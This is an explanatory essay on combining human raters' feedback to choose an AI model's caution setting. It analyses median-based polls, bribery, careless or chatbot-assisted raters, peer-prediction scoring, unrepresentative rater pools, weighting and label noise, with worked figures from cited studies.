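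If the developer could observe the weights directly, this method would be exactly strategyproof. It is only approximately strategyproof when the weights are estimated from labels, because an estimate can have the wrong sign. A rater who wants slightly more warnings might be recorded as wanting fewer, and could reduce that risk by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater can gain at most order κ√(d/m) by lying, where κ is large if the rater's pairs reveal little about some of the behaviours the model could end up with.

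If everyone is honest, the loss in average reward compared with the best policy is at most of order

√(d/c) + κ × c × √(d/m),

where κ need only reflect how well each rater's pairs cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median of the weights in place of their average, and the second from errors in the estimates.

The first term falls as the panel grows, but the second rises in proportion to c unless each rater gives many more labels. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must give four times as many labels, so the total number of labels rises eightfold. The table divides a million labels among different numbers of raters, with κ and d set to 1 and constants and logarithms omitted.

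| Raters | Labels from each | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 55,600 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 143,000 | 7 | 0.003 | 54,000 |

If weights and features lie between −1 and 1, the loss can't exceed 2, so the last two rows guarantee nothing. The best choice is about 18 raters, but each would have to label more pairs than anyone could by working every evening for a year. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case that matters most here, a large panel in which each person gives a few bits of information.

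That doesn't prove the method performs badly with large panels. Kleine Buening and colleagues' lower bound for any RLHF method is of order √(d/m), with no factor of c, so a better analysis or method might remove that factor. The panel poll avoids the problem by not fitting a reward for each person, but it requires knowing the scale in advance.

The first term is also somewhat doubtful, because the proof assumes that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average in a large panel. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 1. The median is −0.1 and the average is 0.34, and adding raters won't close the gap. The method sets the feature to its minimum, although the average reward would be higher at the maximum.

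### What it costs to buy raters

The median's protection against coordinated lies depends on raters caring only about the outcome, but a company or a campaign can pay them to lie.

Suppose someone controls 10 of every 100 raters and has them all report 127. At most 50 reports can lie below the median, so at least 40 of the 90 honest raters lie at or above it. In the worst case, 50 honest raters are at 0 and 40 are at 127, and the 10 controlled reports move the median to 127. The honest raters' total distance from the outcome is then 50 × 127, compared with 40 × 127 if the outcome were 0, so their social cost is 25% above the minimum. The bound 1 + 4γ/(1 − 2γ) gives the same 25%, with a rank error of γ = 5/90 because the outcome has moved past 5 of the 90 honest raters.

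For a captured share a, the increase is at most 2a/(1 − 2a):

| Share captured | Worst population | Evenly spread population |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 25% | 100% | 11% |

As the share of captured raters approaches one half, the worst case grows without limit. But if the honest raters all want 0, capturing a tenth of the raters can't move the median, while it would raise the mean to 12.7.

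Drawing a random panel adds to the error caused by sold answers. If a tenth of the population has sold its answers, the worst-case limit on the excess social cost for the panel of 738 rises from 22% to 57%.

A smaller panel also makes each member more valuable to a briber. A lobby that would gain a million dollars from a higher caution setting could offer about one dollar each to a tenth of ten million users (a million people), but more than 13,000 dollars each to a tenth of a 738-person panel (74 people). In the relay poll, the lobby might need to bribe only part of one group, because later groups can't correct an earlier group's mistake.

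But the lobby has this advantage only once it knows who is on the panel. Before the draw, it would have to bribe a tenth of all users to expect a tenth of the members. A developer can therefore retain most of the protection of a full poll by drawing the panel late, keeping the names secret and collecting the answers within hours. A standing pool of contractors who rate the same model for months gives a lobby much more time to find them.

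A small panel gives raters who care about the outcome more reason to think before answering. If opinion on a threshold is evenly divided, a member of a panel of 57 has about an 11% chance of casting the deciding answer, compared with about 0.03% in a poll of ten million.

### Do raters steer models on purpose?

There is very little evidence that raters lie to influence the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove what a strategic rater could gain, but neither group documents a rater who tried. Most raters would also find it hard to work out a useful lie, because they don't see the other answers or know how the developer will combine them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that this lack of information may weaken the incentive to manipulate.

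The closest experimental evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play this game and told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

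In five experiments reported in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, participants changed their choices to teach an AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. Many kept up the new behaviour in a later session, after the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and between one and six dollars were at stake.

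Ordinary people will adjust their answers to shape an AI, even for strangers' benefit, but this may not count as lying. A participant who would privately accept one dollar out of six, but rejects it to train the AI, is showing how they think an AI should behave, which is what an RLHF developer wants to know. It would be harmful if raters misstated their view of the right behaviour to move the result beyond it, but Treiman and colleagues didn't test for this.

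### Raters who want to be finished

Evidence of careless or outsourced work is much easier to find. Futurism reports on internal documents, obtained by *Inc.* magazine, about a project in which the data-labelling company Scale AI helped train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with material described in the documents as spam, including gibberish and GPT-generated text.

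Inaccurate answers aren't always the worker's fault. In a survey of data workers by the American union CWA, more than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time felt that it was often too short for accurate work.

Small differences in the effort an answer requires can change what people report. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and this group marked fewer figures as wrong. Their accuracy was about the same as the other group's, because they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures.

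The panel poll gives raters a similar reason to answer dishonestly. Members in the minority at a threshold are asked no further questions, so a bored member who expects most people to want low caution can finish after one question by claiming to want more than 63. Enough of these answers would push the result away from what raters believe the majority wants. The developer can remove this incentive by asking everyone all seven questions for the same fee, but would then have to collect more answers.

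Other raters have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people also has a drawback, since some may hold real but unsettled views.

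### Answers from a language model

A rater can also let a language model do the work. The estimates of how many do this differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Who or what the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 800 users of the survey platform Prolific, by their own account | Nearly a third had used a language model in some survey work |
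| Keystroke study | 928 Prolific participants, May to July 2025 | About 9% gave outsourced answers |
| Prolific's own study | About 4,800 responses from 12 companies | Under 1% showed signs of a bot |
| Prolific's own study | 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk | About 16% showed signs of a bot |

The first figure comes from Stanford Graduate School of Business and covers anyone who had ever used such help with an open-ended question. The second comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which compared what participants typed with what they submitted. The last two, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), concern surveys that software completed from start to finish. Prolific funded that study and built its detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't check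 the tool. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, thinks the flagged answers came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because they were much worse than a modern chatbot's.

All of these surveys contained written answers, in which the use of a language model leaves traces. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing answers from language models, which they most often recognized by style or unusually fast completion. Copying is harder to detect in yes-or-no answers, because they have no style and an honest answer may also be quick. But copying may also be less common when the task is a single click, since asking a chatbot takes longer than guessing.

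If raters copy their answers from AI models, the damage depends on whether the copied answers agree. Raters who consult the same model will tend to land on the same side of a threshold, much as bribed raters would. If 9% of a panel did this, the formula for captured raters would allow up to a 22% increase in social cost for the rest, even if nobody intended to manipulate the result.

### Paying for better answers

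Offering raters a bonus for good work doesn't reliably improve it. Beck and colleagues offered half of their annotators a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but accuracy didn't improve. They suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. They could reward accuracy because their task had right answers. A developer asking how cautious an AI should be can't do this, because only the rater knows what they prefer.

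*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* sets out a larger test with about 3,000 participants. The test varies basic pay, bonuses, penalties for AI use and tools that discourage it, and the tasks include data labelling.

A developer can catch raters who aren't reading by adding check questions, such as pairs where one response is plainly nonsense. Someone clicking at random gets each pair right half the time, so only 3% of random clickers would pass five in a row. But a language model passes these checks easily. In the keystroke study, participants who outsourced their answers did better than the honest ones by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a filter for quality would have favoured them. They were less consistent on questionnaire scales, so repeated questions may be a better check than hard ones.

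Check questions do harm if they cover matters of taste. If a developer scores raters against its staff's view of the right level of caution, raters who want to keep the job will learn to predict that view, and the poll will measure what the staff want.

*Peer prediction* scores raters against other raters' answers instead of an answer key. The crudest version pays a bonus to raters who agree with a randomly chosen peer. If 60% of raters say that their ideal point is not above 63, a rater whose ideal point is 90 earns the bonus 40% of the time by telling the truth and 60% of the time by lying. This doesn't change the estimated median if everyone guesses the majority correctly, because the majority answer at every threshold stays the same. But if raters wrongly believe that most people want more caution, the estimate reflects that belief instead of their actual preferences.

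Better versions correct for this. The Bayesian truth serum, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists among them, also asks raters to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. Another approach subtracts how often two raters agree on different questions from how often they agree on the same question. A rater who always says no then scores zero, because they agree with their peers equally often in both cases.

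Raters who copy a language model defeat this scoring method too, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025). Two raters who copy the same model agree on every question they share, while their answers to different questions match perhaps half the time, so they score better than most honest raters. Zhang and colleagues have the developer collect a language model's answers as well, and compare raters only on questions to which that model gave the same answer. The two copiers then agree every time, on different questions as well as shared ones, so they score zero.

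In tests on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models, this method could work against raters who copied the model's answers or guessed on some questions, if the developer consulted the same model. It can't be relied on against raters who form an opinion first and then decide when to copy.

The method also assumes that raters are alike, which is a serious problem for polls about values. Suppose 30% of raters always prefer the safer of two responses, the other 70% always prefer the less safe one, and the safer one is equally likely to come first or second. A member of the minority agrees with a random peer 30% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so their score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. They would score 0.2 if they voted with the majority. If the developer pays raters by this score, honest members of the minority lose money, and if the developer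 removes low scorers, the minority disappears from the data.

Developers can avoid much of this by polling the model's users in a short session for a flat fee. Users have a reason to care about the setting, and some may want to move it toward their own preference, but they can't gain by lying when the setting is chosen by the median.

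## Who is sampled and how noisy the answers are

A developer can get the wrong median even when every rater answers honestly. The guarantee for a random sample assumes that everyone the model affects is equally likely to be sampled and that every answer is correct. Real feedback breaks both assumptions. A larger sample makes up for mistakes if they are equally common in both directions, but it can't correct for a pool of raters whose views differ from the population's.

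### Who the raters are

Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") is a widely used public dataset of human feedback. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 people behind HH's 169,352 comparisons and classes them as unrepresentative. A random sample of the same size would make a decent panel, with an average rank error below 4%.

Later researchers tried harder to find a cross-section of people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid crowdworkers £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. In Huang, Siddarth and colleagues' *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and the researchers trained a model to follow the most widely accepted ones. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared people's rankings of responses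 with its Model Spec, the written rules for its models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired annotators at $28 to $90 an hour for a dataset called Community Alignment. The largest project, HUMAINE, compared 28 models and is described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). All three authors work for Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants.

| Project | Raters | Where they live | Who is missing or under-represented |
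|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Worldwide, but mostly the West | People who don't speak English, non-white and less educated people |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | US | People unfamiliar with generative AI |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 | 19 countries, a third in the US | People who can't read English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | People outside the labelling platform |
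| HUMAINE | 23,404 | US and UK | People outside Prolific |

Everyone in the table chose to take part. Dai (2026) points out in *Who is the public?* that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that nobody knows exactly how this affects who signs up.

Dai also asks whether the relevant public is a model's users or everyone it affects. The choice matters because, in polls, Claude users are generally positive about AI while a representative sample of Americans is generally negative. A developer who polls only users estimates the users' median, which may be the wrong target for a setting that also affects other people.

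### Measured differences between groups

In HUMAINE, age divided raters more than politics or ethnicity did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth.

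Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied by region too. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Chance probably explains part of this, since rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

They then tested how well an unrepresentative group chooses a model for everyone. Small groups of raters picked the model they rated highest on average, and the test measured how much the other participants liked it. Larger representative groups tended to choose better than smaller ones. In the US sample, 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100. A group of 100 white people chose slightly better than a representative group for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white.

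These studies measured rankings of models, not ideal points on a scale, so they don't show how far the median of a typical rater pool is from the population median.

### A biased pool stays biased

Suppose 60% of the population wants the caution setting at 0 and 40% wants it at 127, and people in the second group are twice as likely to join the pool. For every 60 members who want 0, the pool then has 80 who want 127. Larger samples are more likely to have the wrong majority: it happens 69% of the time with 11 people, 93% of the time with 101, and almost always with 1,001.

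The pool's median is at the population's 60th percentile, a rank error of 10%. The social cost is therefore 1.5 times the minimum, no matter how many raters the developer asks.

If we know how uneven participation is, we can bound the error it causes. Suppose nobody is more than R times as likely to join the pool as anybody else. At any threshold, the pool can side with the population's minority only if the majority is at most R times as large. The number of people who disagree with the pool's answer is then at most R times the minimum. Adding up these disagreements over all thresholds gives the total distance between the pool's median and people's preferences, so that distance is also at most R times the minimum.

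If a developer shows a threshold question in randomly chosen conversations, someone who uses the model every day is about 30 times as likely to see it as someone who uses it once a month, so the limit on the ratio is 30. Both kinds of user are common. In PRISM, 7% of participants used language models daily and 20% used them monthly. Randomly choosing accounts instead of conversations removes this bias, but people can still ignore the question. If 15% of cautious users reply and 10% of the others do, R is 1.5.

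### What weighting and quotas can correct

A developer who knows raters' ages can give more weight to under-represented age groups. Suppose half the population is under 45 but 80% of the raters are. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older rater gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The developer then picks the setting with half the total weight on either side. With these weights, 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 640 randomly sampled ones, because the result depends heavily on 200 older people. Raters might gain by misreporting their age, though they still can't gain by misreporting their ideal points.

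Weighting by age corrects the bias if people who join the pool have the same views as people of the same age who don't. It doesn't help if people sign up because they are enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts of every age want less caution than others their age.

Weighting also can't represent groups that are entirely absent from the sample. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data. They assumed the bias would be small, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But if a median poll left out the other 42%, and all of them wanted more caution than the median participant, the outcome would sit at the population's 29th percentile for caution, and its social cost could be about 2.4 times the minimum.

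Stratified sampling fixes the number of raters from each group in advance. Petrova and colleagues did this for 22 groups, then weighted the results to match census data. This guarantees enough answers from small groups and removes the risk of drawing too many young people by chance. The gain in precision can be modest. If 30% of younger people and 70% of older people give answers above a threshold, and the groups are equally large, the developer needs 16% fewer raters than with a simple random sample of the same precision. Stratifying doesn't solve the problem of volunteers, because people in each group still decide whether to join.

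Citizens' assemblies use *sortition*, a lottery that picks a panel subject to quotas. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used it to draw 145 people from 1,394 PRISM raters, forming a panel that roughly matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Of all the lotteries that met the quotas, they used the one that maximises the lowest chance any rater has of being picked, then the second lowest, and so on.

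Copies of a Llama model were trained on different sets of raters, and GPT-5.2 judged their answers against the public's rules from Collective Constitutional AI. The copy trained on the panel beat the copy trained on all raters 61.8% of the time. A third copy, trained on all raters but with each weighted by their chance of a place on the panel, beat the unweighted copy only 52.0% of the time.

Representativeness alone doesn't easily explain this gap. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, so both target the same mix of people. They trained on only one panel, and its advantage may come from those particular 145 people. Only 56 of them took part from the US, though the panel was meant to resemble US adults. Sana and colleagues also call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

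### Mistakes that cancel out

Now suppose that the sample is a fair one, but each answer to a threshold question is wrong with probability q, independently and whoever gives it. If a share s of the population is above the threshold, the expected share of yes answers is

s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)(s − 1/2).

The majority stays on the same side, so the median doesn't move, but the majority's lead shrinks to 1 − 2q times its true size. If 20% of answers are wrong, a 55/45 split looks like 53/47. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the sample must be 1/(1 − 2q)² times as large. The table applies this to the relay poll, in which each person answers one question.

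| Wrong answers | Growth in sample | People needed for the relay poll |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,900 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 8,500 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 10,800 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 19,200 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 43,300 |
| 40% | 25 | 173,000 |

The panel poll needs a change before this formula applies to it. Suppose every member wants 127 and 20% of answers are wrong. Anyone who mistakenly says no at 63 drops out and counts as below every later threshold. After three questions, only 51% of the panel still counts as above 111, and after a fourth, only 41% counts as above 119. The search then goes back below 119 and, with a large panel, ends at 115 instead of 127. The developer can prevent this by putting every question to every member and ignoring their earlier answers when counting, which takes seven answers from each person.

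The formula also assumes that people on both sides of a threshold make mistakes equally often. Suppose that 60% of people want 50 and 40% want 127. At the threshold of 63, the first group finds the choice difficult and gets it wrong 30% of the time, while the second group finds it easy and never does. The share of yes answers is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 58%, so the search goes into the upper half, although the median is 50. The error arises only because people close to the threshold make more mistakes than people far from it, not because any rater leans towards caution.

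### How often raters are wrong

A developer can estimate q, the chance that a rater gives a mistaken answer, by asking the same questions twice, as in the test for circular preferences. If mistakes are independent, the share of raters who give the same answer both times is a = 1 − 2q(1 − q). This means (1 − 2q)² = 2a − 1, so the sample must grow by a factor of 1/(2a − 1) to offset these mistakes.

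In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This corresponds to an error rate of 20%, so the sample would need to be 2.8 times as large as if answers had no errors. When people had first found one response only slightly better, they chose it again 58.6% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 29%. This fits the idea that mistakes are more common when a choice is close.

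With only 75 comparisons, the growth factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 6.7, and the uncertainty is larger still because the answers came from just ten people. People's measured reliability is too high when they remember their first answer and too low when they change their minds for good reasons.

Ties suggest that questions about safety may be especially noisy. Petrova and colleagues let participants declare a tie, which they did in 10% of judgments about the overall winner but 65% of judgments about trust, ethics and safety. If participants had instead tossed a coin whenever they saw a tie on trust, ethics and safety, the error rate would have been 32.5%, and the sample would have to be about eight times as large. But participants chose their own topics, many of which probably had little to do with safety. Pairs that a developer writes to differ in caution should produce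 fewer ties.

### Disagreement between people

Estimating q from how often different people disagree would be a mistake. Suppose 55% of people are above a threshold, 45% are below it, and everyone answers correctly. Two random people then give the same answer 50.5% of the time. Putting that figure into the formula for repeated answers gives an error rate of 45% and a sample 100 times as large as necessary. The original sample size already allows for disagreement between people, so only errors in individual people's answers require more raters.

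In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree in two datasets: MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. After setting aside cases with only ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per pair.

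| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreements came from differences in taste or from prompts with more than one reasonable reading. Even the last row of the table refers to mistakes by the language model, which annotators may have missed or judged differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response almost as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree.

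### Errors that lean one way

A bias that raters share moves the median, but independent mistakes at the same rate on both sides don't. Suppose the more cautious response is always longer, and 10% of the people who want less caution pick it anyway because they like long answers, while nobody makes the opposite mistake. A majority then appears to want more caution than a given level whenever more than 44.4% of people really do, so the poll finds the population's 55.6th percentile instead of its median. In the worst population, this raises the social cost by 25%, the same as when a briber controls a tenth of the raters. Adding raters doesn't reduce this increase, whereas 56% more raters would make up for independent mistakes in 10% of answers on each side.

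There is some evidence of such leanings. Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers got higher scores in PRISM, even though they had told the models to use no more than 50 words. Answers with numbered points or a question at the end also scored higher. But length, formatting and refusals together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

Reward models can have similar leanings. In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the HH dataset rewarded eloquence and a positive tone as well as harmlessness. But training on HH had reduced the reward for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 points, so the HH labels don't seem to be the source of that leaning. The reward model's preference also differed from the human choice in 26% of pairs. Mistakes by either the raters or the reward model can cause these disagreements, so the 26% isn't an estimate of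 q.

A developer can turn a one-sided error into a symmetric one by making the cautious response the longer one in half of the pairs. The 10% of people who always choose the longer response then say yes and no equally often, whatever their ideal points. Their answers are wrong half the time, so q is 5%, and the sample has to grow by only 23%. This works whether people choose longer responses out of inattention or real preference, because neither is evidence about caution. Flattery is harder to balance, because a response that flatters one rater may contradict another.

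### One rater per prompt

A panel of 738 people is large enough for a threshold question if all of them answer it, but preference datasets usually spread their labels over many prompts.

| Dataset | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|
| HH | 1 |
| PRISM | 1 |
| MultiPref | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A single label can't show whether people are split 51/49 or 99/1. Even ten raters are fewer than the roughly 17 that keep the average excess in social cost within 10%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected much larger samples in a separate survey, which showed 20 prompts to each of 15,000 people. About 5,000 people saw each prompt, but the survey covered only 60 prompts.

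A developer has to pool labels from different prompts to get a panel-sized sample from an ordinary dataset. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and new people at once. Pooling labels depends on similar assumptions. Pairs on different topics must test the same threshold on the caution scale, and each rater's preferred level of caution must be the same on every topic.

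Raters often don't have a single preference that holds in every situation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of 1,500 written answers from PRISM, found that people distinguish between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. Drawing each rater's topic at random would get around this problem, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked more about elections and travel, and that Americans asked more about abortion than people elsewhere. If one group appears to want more caution, the reason may be the topics it chose rather than a difference in preferences.

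Pooling also makes a dataset look larger than it is. The 115 people who labelled HH gave an average of nearly 1,500 labels each. If they all gave the same number, and any two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 169,352 labels would contain about as much information as 1,140 labels from different people. More labels from the same 115 people could never raise that figure above 1,150. HH doesn't record who gave which label, so a developer can't check the correlation.

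Finally, the responses shown to raters have to reflect the range of values that raters hold. Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated sets of four responses by sampling repeatedly from the same model, as most datasets do. On average across 21 models, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards religious or traditional values, and only 30% contained one that put economic and physical security first. Raters who held those values therefore usually had no response that matched them. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.
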